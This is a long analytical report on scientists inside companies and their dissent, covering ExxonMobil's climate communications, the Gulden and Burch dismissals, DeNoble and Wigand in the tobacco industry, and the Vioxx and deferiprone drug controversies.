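Supran and Oreskes tried to measure this gap. They gathered 187 documents from 1977 to 2014, including 36 advertorials (paid advertisements written in the style of editorials) from *The New York Times*. ExxonMobil itself had put forward most of the scientific papers and 22 of the 32 internal documents, and had challenged its critics to read them all. One of the two researchers coded every document according to whether it acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and caused by people. As a check, both independently coded 36 documents chosen at random, and they agreed on a document's overall position 89% of the time.

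They did not count doubts that were reasonable when written. Doubt that the world was warming counted against a document only if it was dated after 1990, and doubt that people were responsible counted only if it was dated after 1995, because the IPCC first reached those conclusions in those years.

| Type of document | Number | Took a position on whether warming is real and human-caused | Acknowledged it, among those taking a position | Doubted that it could be solved at an acceptable cost, among all |
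|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 83% | 3% |
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 80% | 9% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and pamphlets | 47 | 35 | 66% | 19% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 64% |

Of the advertorials that took a position on the cause of warming, 81% expressed only doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had contributed to climate science but had misled the public about it.

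The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 17% plainly acknowledged human-caused warming, and 61% mixed acknowledgment with doubt. Nearly all the internal documents also predate 1990, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. The peer-reviewed papers are a fairer comparison, because those from the late 1990s and early 2000s contradicted advertorials from the same years.

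ExxonMobil's main reply was *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), by Vijay Swarup, the company's vice president of research and development. Swarup objected that the study held Exxon responsible for advertisements that Mobil had published before the merger. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he also complained that the study covered less than 3% of the available advertorials and that Greenpeace, which campaigns against the company, had selected them.

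Swarup also cited a review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor whom ExxonMobil had hired. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, Neuendorf argued that people without prior views should have done the coding, but one of the authors had stated a view of the company on Twitter in 2015. Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change* reports that she also criticized the study for selecting documents inconsistently and for having no data on how the public received the advertorials.

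In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that at most 4% of the companies' advertorials took any position on global warming, so a study of the subject could use only a small share of them. They had labelled each advertorial with the company that ran it. They also presented a 1983 Mobil report warning that doubling carbon dioxide might warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3°C and that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. They reviewed 1,448 advertisements for the *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977-2014)'* and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.

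Neuendorf had a point that two authors who share a view can agree in their coding and both be biased. But it would take an enormous bias to produce a gap between 83% and 12%. *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) also notes that the authors had released 121 pages of supporting material so that others could check their work. Neuendorf was also right that the study measured what the companies published, not what readers came to believe.

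Swarup's complaint about Mobil matters more for the question of dissent, since an Exxon researcher in 1997 could hardly have been expected to protest another company's advertising. But the complaint does not apply to Raymond's speech or to what the merged company published. In 2000 an ExxonMobil advertorial headed "Unsettled Science" used a reconstruction of Sargasso Sea temperatures by Lloyd Keigwin, an outside scientist at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. Keigwin publicly called this "very misleading", because one part of the Atlantic does not represent the planet.

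### Scoring the projections

In 2023 Supran, the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes published a second study, in the journal *Science*, which compared the warming projections in the company's documents and papers with the temperatures that followed. They gave the projections a skill score, which is 100% for a projection that matches the observed rate of warming and zero for one that does no better than assuming no warming. If the world warmed by 0.20°C a decade, for example, a projection of 0.25°C would score 75%. The company's projections scored between 67% and 75% on average, about as well as those of independent scientists, according to the Sierra Club, an environmental group. The projections that Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

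Cohen's memorandum is stronger evidence than these scores of what Exxon understood in the 1980s. Exxon's managers learned from it that their own researchers agreed with most other scientists, but they could not have known the scores at the time.

### Why so few researchers objected

There may be no record of some objections. The internal documents that Supran and Oreskes studied end in 1995 and mostly predate the advertising, so they would not include a researcher's protest from 1997. Still, no Exxon climate researcher became known as an opponent of the campaign while it ran, and there are several possible reasons.

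One explanation is that the researchers had no hidden finding to reveal. Tobacco companies suppressed research by their own scientists, but Supran and Oreskes accept ExxonMobil's claim that it did not. Publishing papers on warming was part of the Exxon scientists' job, and the company later cited more than 50 such papers in its defence. Any disagreement would have been about advertising and lobbying, which were outside the researchers' work, and no regulator was responsible for checking what an oil company told newspaper readers about the climate. This explanation fits the evidence well. Cohen won his argument about publication, which was a scientific matter, and nothing in Inside Climate News' account suggests that the researchers had a say in the communications plan.

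Timing also explains much of the silence. Black retired in 1983 and died in 1988, according to Inside Climate News' *James F. Black*, and the earliest advertorial in the 2017 study dates from 1989, seven years after the tanker project ended. Exxon's cuts to the programme had left few climate researchers to object, and Kheshgi had few colleagues who could have joined him if he had wanted to. But the cuts cannot explain why former researchers stayed quiet, since Exxon could no longer dismiss them. Edward Garvey, a key researcher on the tanker project, called it "a sad point" that Exxon had given up its chance to lead the discussion, but he said so in an interview for the 2015 investigation, long after the advertising began.

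Some of the scientists came to agree with the company. Inside Climate News reports that several who had confirmed the consensus, including Cohen and Edward David, the former president of Exxon Research and Engineering, later published views contrary to it. Both signed a 2012 article in *The Wall Street Journal*, "No Need to Panic About Global Warming". By then, they were unlikely to have been motivated by fear for their jobs. They may have changed their minds because of the evidence, or years among colleagues who doubted the science may have influenced them. Either way, Cohen's 1982 memorandum is poor evidence that he privately opposed what Exxon said in the 1990s.

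Martin Hoffert, a physicist at New York University, worked with Exxon's modellers as a consultant in the 1980s. Dependence on a salary does not explain his silence about the company, since he had a university post and published freely. In 2002 he was the lead author, and Kheshgi a co-author, of a paper warning that unchecked emissions could eventually warm the world by as much as it had cooled in the last ice age. But he did not speak out about Exxon until October 2019, when he told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives that the company had publicly promoted views its own scientists knew were wrong. Nobody with the power to act had asked him to speak before then. By 2019 reporters had published the internal documents, state attorneys general had investigated the company, and Congress was asking for witnesses.

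### The dismissal of Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch

Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch, computational scientists at ExxonMobil, disputed a single valuation rather than the company's climate strategy. They thought ExxonMobil was overvaluing its oil in the Delaware Basin, part of the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, by about $20 billion. In April 2019 the company told investors that it planned to produce more than a million barrels a day from the Permian as early as 2024. Internal forecasts for the Delaware Basin assumed a "learning curve" in which drilling would become more than twice as fast within five years. Gulden checked public data on more than 10,000 wells and found that drilling times had hardly changed for several years. Burch calculated that the learning curve alone raised the 2025 production forecast for one area by 45%.

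Both took their concerns to management and to human resources during 2019. Burch challenged the assumption at a meeting of the whole planning team in October, and Gulden then reported possible securities fraud. In November he wrote to human resources that planners had been told to "turn any knobs we could" in the software to raise the forecasts. ExxonMobil did not dismiss either of them at that point.

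After *The Wall Street Journal* asked ExxonMobil in August 2020 about its plans for the Permian, the company reviewed the electronic records of about ten employees and then focused on Gulden and Burch. The *Journal*'s article appeared on 13 September and quoted Gulden's husband, Enrique Rosero, a geoscientist who had left ExxonMobil in July. Rosero said the company had punished him for asking questions about its climate strategy. ExxonMobil dismissed Gulden in October and Burch in December.

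They complained to the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. ExxonMobil told the agency that the dismissals had nothing to do with the 2019 complaints. It said Burch had sent company files to his personal email account, deleted files during the investigation and given inconsistent answers. It said it had lost confidence in Gulden because she was married to a source for the article, had criticised the company in messages and seemed to be looking for another job. It also argued that the act does not protect disclosures to the press.

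OSHA's *Secretary's Findings* (2022) rejected this defence. Burch denied sending out anything confidential, and ExxonMobil's lead investigator admitted that he could not tell what the files contained. The company's auditors had told a vice-president that Gulden was "guilty" by association with her husband. ExxonMobil offered no example of another employee it had disciplined for the same offence, and OSHA concluded that the company would not have investigated either scientist if it had not suspected them of talking to a reporter. The agency had to decide only whether the two had reasonably believed that the valuation was wrong, not whether it was. On 6 October 2022 it ordered ExxonMobil to reinstate them immediately and to pay about $394,000 to Gulden and $374,000 to Burch, plus their legal fees.

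Gulden and Burch had advantages that the climate researchers lacked. They disputed a figure that could be checked against drilling records, a law against securities fraud covered the subject, and an agency had to answer them. They could also rely on each other's analyses. Rosero's questions about climate strategy would have been much harder to fit under that law.

ExxonMobil refused to obey the order to reinstate them, and in 2023 a federal judge in New Jersey ruled that the court had no power to enforce a preliminary order. In April 2024 an administrative law judge dismissed one of their two claims, which rested on the part of the act that OSHA had read as protecting contact with reporters. The remaining claim, that ExxonMobil had punished them for their internal complaints, may be harder to prove because the company kept both on for about a year after they complained. Two months after the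 dismissal, they took that claim to federal court, as the act allows when the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days. This ended the department's case and its reinstatement order, so the Third Circuit appeals court held in *Gulden v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2024) that there was nothing left to enforce.

In the latest known step, the New Jersey court transferred the lawsuit to Texas in May 2025, according to Midpage's *Gulden v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2025). More than four years after the dismissals, no court had ruled on whether they were lawful.

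## Tobacco company scientists at Philip Morris and Brown and Williamson

Exxon published its climate research when nobody was suing oil companies over global warming. Cigarette makers, by contrast, had faced lawsuits from sick smokers since the 1950s, so anything a company scientist wrote about disease or addiction could become evidence against the company. The cigarette companies publicly denied that nicotine was addictive. At Philip Morris and Brown and Williamson, lawyers had a say in what scientists could study and publish, and secrecy contracts bound some of them for life.

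### Rats and levers at Philip Morris

In April 1980 Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, a psychologist who had studied the effects of alcohol and other drugs on animals, to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company was looking for a nicotine analogue, a slightly altered molecule that would keep nicotine's effect on the brain without straining the heart and blood vessels. Two decades later, in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, given for the government's racketeering case against the industry, DeNoble recalled being excited that a tobacco company wanted to make its product safer.

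To compare the analogues with nicotine, DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele tested whether rats would work to get them. They put each rat in a chamber with two levers, one that did nothing and one that pumped a dose of the drug into the rat's vein. If the rat pressed the second lever more and more often, and kept doing so, the drug counted as a reinforcer. The National Institute on Drug Abuse, a federal research agency, used the same basic procedure to test whether a drug was likely to be abused.

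Other researchers had already tried to get rats to press a lever for nicotine, but they had used food to get the rats started, so they could not be sure that nicotine alone kept the rats pressing. DeNoble's team delivered each dose in three or four seconds instead of 11 to 13 and found that the rats needed no food to start pressing. The rats pressed more often when the doses were smaller. They stopped taking nicotine after receiving a drug that blocks its effects in the brain, but continued after receiving one that blocks its effects only in the rest of the body, so they were evidently pressing for what nicotine did to their brains.

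Mele also showed that rats developed tolerance, needing higher doses over time for the same effect. In other experiments, rats pressed a lever for mixtures of nicotine and acetaldehyde, another component of smoke, at doses too small to attract them to either one alone. Executives in New York asked which ratio of the two was most reinforcing. The laboratory code-named acetaldehyde E-44. DeNoble never learned whether the company used the finding in a cigarette.

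None of this proved that people become addicted to nicotine. Rats worked less hard for nicotine than for cocaine or amphetamine, and their behaviour did not change when the researchers took the nicotine away. DeNoble wrote memoranda explaining to managers that a drug that rats will press a lever for is not necessarily addictive. But alcohol is a weak reinforcer in rats too, and a willingness to work for a drug is one of the main signs that it can be abused. His supervisor, recommending him for promotion in 1983, called the lack of withdrawal effects "most important for PM and the industry". The study that found no withdrawal effects was the only one that managers encouraged him to publish.

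### The withdrawn paper

Staff brought the animals into the building at night or very early in the morning. For about two years they could not discuss their work at research meetings, and only directors and more senior managers received the written reports. Even so, in January 1983 the company allowed DeNoble to submit a paper on the lever experiments to the journal *Psychopharmacology*, which accepted it that September.

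By then the work worried people outside the research department. In late 1982 DeNoble had presented it at the New York headquarters, where a senior executive, Ross Millhiser, asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". Starting in early 1983, lawyers spent about six months at the laboratory reviewing and copying its documents. Managers told DeNoble to withdraw the paper in July and promoted him in August.

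That November the company's president, Shep Pollack, came to watch a rat press for nicotine and asked whether it meant that nicotine was addicting. Fred Newman, a company lawyer, told DeNoble not to answer. When DeNoble explained that a government agency would use the same test, Newman replied, "Dammit, you've made us into a pharmaceutical company!" Federal law treats a product intended to affect the body as a drug, so evidence that Philip Morris sold cigarettes for their effect on the brain could have brought them under FDA regulation.

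Managers considered moving the acetaldehyde work to Switzerland, to a university or to an outside contractor. In January 1984 they told DeNoble to expand the laboratory instead. On 5 April, his manager praised the team's work and ordered him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. DeNoble said the reason given was that the research conflicted with the industry's position in litigation. When he returned the following week to open a safe, the equipment and data were gone.

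DeNoble found another job within a week or two, but his confidentiality agreement had no end date. In 1985 he asked permission to publish and Philip Morris refused. The next year he and Mele sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology* anyway and spoke at two conferences. A company lawyer wrote to them after each talk, the second time threatening action over any further breach. One paper, on where in the brain nicotine acts, had already gone to press. They withdrew the lever paper a second time, and it never appeared in a journal.

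DeNoble had not opposed the company's strategy while he worked there. He had sketched a cigarette design that would deliver nicotine analogues or acetaldehyde, and at his managers' request he had reviewed public health bodies' statements on addiction without using his inside knowledge. He objected only when the company kept a finding secret because it disliked the result, and his objection had no effect for ten years. He distinguished this secrecy from the ordinary practice of delaying publication to secure a patent.

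FDA investigators contacted him in February 1994, and he told them about the secrecy agreement. The agency, led by David Kessler, was investigating whether companies controlled nicotine to keep people smoking. On 25 March Kessler disclosed that the withdrawn study existed to a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman, who released the study six days later. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Philip Morris denied both that its research had found nicotine addictive and that it had suppressed the results.

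The first denial was partly defensible because the findings were cautious, but the second was not. In the Deseret News article *Firm Forced Withdrawal of '83 Study on Nicotine*, the journal's editor confirmed that the company had made DeNoble withdraw the paper. Jack Henningfield, a leading federal addiction researcher, estimated in the same article that the withdrawal had set the field back by at least six years. DeNoble had sent Henningfield a draft in the early 1980s, so at least one outside expert knew of the work, but other scientists could hardly build on an unpublished draft.

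In mid-April the heads of seven tobacco companies told the subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, as recorded in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. Congress had DeNoble released from his confidentiality agreement, according to SourceWatch's *Victor J. DeNoble*, and on 28 April he and Mele described their experiments to the same subcommittee.

### Jeffrey Wigand at Brown and Williamson

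Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist who had worked for medical-device companies, became head of research at Brown and Williamson in 1989. He was far more senior than DeNoble and earned about $300,000 a year. He expected to help develop a safer cigarette, and that September he discussed the idea in Vancouver with scientists from other companies owned by British American Tobacco, Brown and Williamson's parent.

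Wigand later told a Canadian court that he was reprimanded because the minutes of that meeting mentioned addiction and biological testing, which contradicted the company's public position. J. Kendrick Wells, a company lawyer, then produced a much shorter version of the minutes. According to Wigand, company president Thomas Sandefur told him there would be no research on a safer cigarette, because it would imply that the company's other cigarettes were unsafe and so help people who sued the company. Philip Morris's search for a nicotine analogue carried the same legal risk.

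Wigand also objected to the company's use of coumarin, a pipe tobacco flavouring that had caused tumours in laboratory animals. He wanted it removed at once, and said Sandefur refused because removing it would hurt sales. Brown and Williamson dismissed him on 24 March 1993.

Wigand's severance terms included medical insurance, which he needed for a seriously ill daughter. When the company moved to take it away, he accepted a lifelong confidentiality agreement, according to WeMoral's *Jeffrey Wigand*. OpenAI later put similar pressure on departing employees by tying non-disparagement terms to their equity. Wigand still began looking for ways to talk. In September 1993 he phoned a campaigner, who wanted to help but suspected he was an industry spy.

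Wigand also met Lowell Bergman, a producer at the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, who first employed him as a consultant on another tobacco story. An FDA agent heard about these contacts and asked Wigand for help. PBS reports that he decided to talk to the agency after seeing Sandefur and the other executives testify in April 1994.

### The interview, the deposition and the dossier

CBS recorded an interview with Wigand in 1995 but withheld it that November. Its lawyers feared that Brown and Williamson would sue the network for persuading him to break his contract. Brown and Williamson sued Wigand the same month.

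On 29 November he testified under oath in a lawsuit Mississippi had brought against the industry to recover what the state had spent treating sick smokers. A Kentucky court had ordered him not to disclose company secrets, so he risked jail when he went home. He accused Sandefur of lying to Congress about nicotine and the company's lawyers of repeatedly concealing damaging research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*. The testimony was sealed, but someone leaked it to *The Wall Street Journal*, which published it on 26 January 1996. With the allegations already public, CBS faced less legal risk, and it broadcast the interview on 4 February.

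Brown and Williamson responded mainly by arguing that Wigand could not be trusted. Gordon Smith, a lawyer for the company, told reporters that "this man's life appears to be a pattern of lies", and cited an arrest for shoplifting, a charge of spousal abuse and a lawsuit over child support. The company had hired law firms, private investigators and a public relations consultant to work against him, according to McSpotlight's transcript of the CBS broadcast. In TIME's *Tobacco Blues*, a former colleague of Wigand's said two detectives had come to his house to ask for help with a "personality sketch".

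The investigators' dossier on Jeffrey Wigand ran to about 500 pages, and the consultant offered it to newspapers. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* checked its main claims and found that many of the most serious rested on scant or contradictory evidence. Some were false, including a claim that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting.

Most of the dossier concerned Wigand's private life, which had no bearing on whether a lawyer had rewritten the Vancouver minutes, although a company is entitled to question the honesty of a witness who accuses its chief executive of lying. Industry lawyers later tested his evidence more directly. Legal Newsline's *Insider Wigand compensated generously as unpaid tobacco fact witness* describes one of them handing him five documents about research at a laboratory in Southampton, England, and challenging his claim that lawyers there had edited documents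 before sending them out. Earlier in the same questioning, Wigand had accused the industry's side of destroying documents.

On 20 June 1997 the industry and state attorneys general reached a proposed national settlement, which ended the lawsuit against him. PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* calls his deposition the most important evidence from within the industry. That may overstate its importance, since the companies' own files proved more than any one witness could, but he could explain what those files meant.

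### How lawyers controlled the research

The fullest judgment on the lawyers came from Gladys Kessler, the federal judge in Washington who heard the government's racketeering case. The trial began in September 2004, lasted about nine months and included 84 witnesses. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Kessler (2006) ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. In her introduction, which appears in Clear The Air News' *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), she wrote that lawyers played "an absolutely central role" and that they "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake", vetted papers and destroyed documents.

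Each side in an American lawsuit must normally hand over relevant documents, but may withhold confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice. Tobacco companies could therefore try to claim privilege for research results that a scientist had sent to a lawyer, or that came from a study a lawyer had commissioned. In *Tobacco industry lawyers as "disease vectors"*, Guardino and Daynard searched internal industry documents and concluded that lawyers had manufactured such claims to protect sensitive papers. They also found that lawyers had tried to influence what company scientists believed and had told them not to publish damaging results.

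Lawyers also controlled outside research. They helped choose "special projects" at the industry-financed Council for Tobacco Research and ran separate accounts that paid for other work. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined how lawyers selected such projects and how the industry used the results to influence public policy. Kessler found that the companies also gave grants and large fees to friendly scientists, and often hid the connection when those scientists testified.

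Managers at Philip Morris used a paper's results to decide whether it could be published, whereas lawyers in many industries check research for trade secrets and careless wording. The managers stopped the paper showing that rats would work for nicotine and encouraged DeNoble to publish the one showing no withdrawal effects. Both papers could have been sound, but anyone who saw only the second would have been misled.

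The companies argued in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that the government had not met the requirements of the racketeering law. An appeals court upheld most of Kessler's ruling in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. Kessler doubted the industry's record-keeping because 11 senior Philip Morris executives and officers had violated an order to preserve documents. She fined the company $2.75 million for the violation in 2004, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

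### Why the secrecy broke down

A lawyer's letter stopped DeNoble in 1986, even though he had a new job outside the industry and a colleague who shared the risk. In 1994 he had the support of a congressional subcommittee. A committee or court can order a witness to testify, and a private contract is generally no excuse for refusing. Members of Congress also cannot be sued for what they say in the chamber. Waxman used that protection in July 1995 to describe Philip Morris's secret nicotine research in the Congressional Record (1995), months before CBS kept Wigand off the air for fear of a lawsuit.

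The state lawsuits gave the industry a stronger opponent. Guardino and Daynard write that the companies' aggressive tactics had driven many individual smokers to drop their cases before trial. States had more money, and the companies could not blame them for choosing to smoke. Leaks added to the pressure. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown and Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of its documents, which reached reporters and Congress in 1994. The FDA's investigation, the state cases and private lawsuits together produced "truckloads of damning evidence", in the words of Knowledge at Wharton's *Smoke and Mirrors*, and most of it came from the companies' own files.

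The FDA helped expose the companies even though it did not yet have the power to regulate them. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency authority over tobacco, and Congress granted that authority only in 2009. The FDA's investigation gave DeNoble and Wigand someone to talk to, and what they said became useful to legislators and state lawyers who did have power.

The penalties in the racketeering case were light because an appeals court had ruled that the government could not recover the tobacco companies' past profits. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements about smoking. After years of appeals, the statements appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

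Philip Morris International, which separated from the American company in 2008, now describes its research as "transparent science". Braznell, Laurence and colleagues disputed this in *Keep it a secret* (2024) after examining 24 leaked documents from 2012 to 2020.

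## Drug company scientists: Vioxx, deferiprone and Ranbaxy

Philip Morris could keep DeNoble's rat experiments secret because no agency had a right to see them. A drug company must give the FDA its trial data before it can sell a new drug in the United States, and the agency's own doctors and statisticians reanalyze the data. The company's scientists can therefore expect qualified outsiders to see much of the same evidence they do. The FDA saw the evidence on Merck's painkiller Vioxx, yet the drug stayed on the market for more than four years after a trial linked it to heart attacks.

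### Private doubts at Merck

Merck began selling Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen relieve arthritis just as well but can make the stomach bleed, and Vioxx was supposed to be gentler. To test this, Merck ran the VIGOR trial on 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took Vioxx at twice the usual dose and half took naproxen. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported 2.1 stomach and upper-gut events for every 100 patients treated for a year with Vioxx, against 4.5 with naproxen. But 20 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

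Naproxen might have prevented heart attacks, as aspirin does, or Vioxx might have caused them. VIGOR could not distinguish between these explanations because nobody in the trial took a placebo. Merck said publicly that naproxen had prevented heart attacks.

Its research leaders were less sure in private. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) quotes emails that emerged in lawsuits against the company. On 9 March 2000 Edward Scolnick, president of Merck's research laboratories, wrote that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there" and that the problem was "mechanism based as we worried it was", meaning that the same action in the body that made the drug useful also caused the problem. A month later Merck announced that it had confirmed the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" and had found "NO DIFFERENCE" in cardiovascular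 events between Vioxx and placebos or older painkillers, according to California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*.

In January 2001 Scolnick told Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, that it was "IMPOSSIBLE TO PROVE" that naproxen explained the whole gap. That August another Merck scientist, Briggs Morrison, called the company's reading of its data "wishful thinking, not a critical interpretation of the data".

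In 1997, before VIGOR, Morrison warned that if a trial barred aspirin, patients on Vioxx would have more clots, which would "kill the drug". Alise Reicin, who later co-wrote the VIGOR paper, suggested leaving out people at high risk of heart disease so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident". Gilmartin answered, in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), that scientists at the time expected older painkillers to protect the heart and had no theory that Vioxx might harm it. That is probably true, and even Merck's critics accepted it. But Reicin's suggestion would have hidden the difference from doctors whatever its cause.

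Scolnick had all the data and could write directly to the chief executive, so he had little need for a formal dissent channel. He used his position to argue about what the results meant, not to stop Merck selling the drug, and he discussed patenting a version with an added ingredient to reduce clotting. No Merck scientist became known for taking these doubts outside the company while Vioxx was on sale.

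### What the FDA's access achieved

Merck gave the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000. Shari Targum, an FDA medical reviewer, noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the company's explanation. The FDA discussed the data at a public meeting in February 2001. That August, three cardiologists, one of whom had advised the agency at the meeting, published their own analysis and called for a trial designed to measure the heart risk.

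The data released by the FDA also showed that the VIGOR paper had left out three of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. Including them raised the risk from 4.25 times that of patients on naproxen to 5 times. In 2005 the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, revealed in *Expression of Concern* that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication.

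Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, defended the company in a reply to Krumholz, Ross and colleagues' *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007). He wrote that the extra cases fell after the trial's cut-off date, that Merck had presented them at the FDA's meeting, and that the journal's editor had known of them since August 2001. The trial paper's authors had time to tell readers about these cases in November 2000, so the editors' long wait, though it looks bad, does not excuse them.

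The FDA had the data but could not order a change to the label, a power it gained only in 2007. It negotiated with Merck over the wording until April 2002, when the heart risk went under "Precautions" instead of the more prominent "Warnings". *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005) reports that Merck's sales force meanwhile used a "Cardiovascular Card" that left out VIGOR.

### How Merck treated its outside critics

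Gurkirpal Singh, an arthritis researcher at Stanford University, was one of the doctors Merck paid to talk about Vioxx. He gave 40 talks in seven months, for up to $2,500 each. After the VIGOR trial, he repeatedly asked Merck for the numbers of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. When he did not get them, he added to his lectures a slide of a man hiding under a blanket, to represent the missing data.

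Prakash (2005), in *Documents Suggest Merck Tried to Censor Vioxx Critics*, found that at least 23 Merck executives discussed how to handle Singh. The company cancelled many of his talks, although one employee had reported a colleague's view that "his information is scientifically accurate". According to KIOS (2005), Louis Sherwood, a Merck senior vice president, then telephoned Singh's superior at Stanford, who felt threatened by the call.

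Singh had a conflict of interest, because by July 2000 Pfizer, which sold the rival drug Celebrex, was paying him. Gilmartin told the Senate that Merck had only tried to correct misleading statements about Vioxx, but Merck could have done that by publishing data, without calling Singh's employer. An Australian court later heard that Merck had listed other doctors it wanted to "neutralise" or "discredit", as Moynihan (2009) reported in *Court hears how drug giant Merck tried to “neutralise” and “discredit” doctors*.

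Stanford complained to Gilmartin, and Singh testified that the threats stopped immediately. Merck could cancel Singh's lecture fees, but he still had a university post and an employer willing to defend him.

### The withdrawal and Merck's defence

The evidence that led to Vioxx's withdrawal came from a Merck trial testing whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. The 2,586 patients took either the usual 25 milligrams a day or a placebo. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, counted 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo with confirmed events such as heart attacks and strokes, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years. The trial's outside monitors called Merck on 23 September 2004, and a week later the company withdrew the drug worldwide.

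The rate on Vioxx was thus about 1.9 times the rate on placebo. According to Berman, the corresponding ratio for all cardiovascular events in VIGOR, where the dose was double, was 2.37. The two trials had different patients, but a placebo cannot protect the heart, so Vioxx itself probably caused much of the excess in VIGOR.

Gilmartin argued that Merck had acted as soon as it had proof. He said it had published the main VIGOR findings promptly and had looked at two trials in Alzheimer's patients, where cardiovascular events were no more common on Vioxx than on placebo. Across a database of more than 28,000 patients, the company had found no excess risk against placebo or painkillers other than naproxen. In the bowel trial, the excess risk appeared only after 18 months. His wife had been taking Vioxx until the day Merck withdrew it. Singh had pointed out earlier at the same hearing that deaths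 in the Alzheimer's trials were almost twice as common on Vioxx as on placebo.

Merck's board commissioned a 20-month investigation by a former federal judge, for which the company paid about $21 million. The judge concluded that senior managers had "acted with integrity" but criticised some of the promotion of Vioxx, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*. By early 2007 Merck had won more than two-thirds of the Vioxx cases that juries had decided.

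The managers may well have believed in the drug. But it weakens their defence that Merck considered a dedicated heart study in 2000 and did not run one, partly because staff saw no "compelling marketing need" and feared the message it would send. Merck could say that no placebo-controlled trial had proved harm, but it had not run one to look for it.

David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, applied the excess risk in Merck's trials to the people who had taken Vioxx and estimated 88,000 to 139,000 additional heart attacks and sudden deaths. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, called such estimates speculation. Graham also told senators that FDA managers tried to make safety staff remove labelling recommendations from their reports, which suggests that a regulator can have the same trouble with dissent as the companies it oversees.

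### Nancy Olivieri and deferiprone

Nancy Olivieri treated inherited blood diseases at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and was a professor at the University of Toronto. Many of her patients had thalassaemia, which requires regular blood transfusions. The transfusions leave iron in the body, where it slowly damages the heart and liver. Deferiprone, an experimental drug that removes iron, had done well in a pilot study. The Canadian company Apotex sponsored further trials under contract with her.

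In 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, so that iron was building up again. She decided to tell the patients. Apotex disputed her findings, ended the trials and threatened to sue her if she went public. She warned the patients anyway and published her results.

One of her contracts gave Apotex control over the data until a year after the trial ended. But *Mix Money Medical Research But Don't Ask Us to Take the Medication*, from the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), says that no such clause covered the trials in which she found the risk. CAUT took her side throughout, but if it was right about the contracts, the company's threat had little legal basis. Few doctors could afford to test such a threat in court without their hospital's help.

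Olivieri did not get that help. According to CAUT, the hospital's executive committee publicised Apotex's criticisms of her science. Apotex was also negotiating a very large donation to the university, and those talks stopped when the dispute began. The university and hospital therefore had a financial reason to want her quiet, although neither made the drug. As far as is known, Stanford had no comparable gift at stake when it defended Singh.

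In December 1998 a review commissioned by the hospital's board and led by Arnold Naimark, a former dean of medicine at the University of Manitoba, largely blamed Olivieri. Naimark concluded that she had failed to report the risk properly to the hospital's research ethics board and to protect her patients. He attributed these failures to her worry about her own liability. CAUT's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (2001) contradicted Naimark's review and supported Olivieri. It also warned that the policy failures behind the case persisted at many Canadian institutions.

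Each inquiry favoured the side that commissioned it. The decision of Ontario's medical licensing body is more persuasive because that body belonged to neither side. It examined complaints about her conduct and cleared her, as CAUT's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* recounts.

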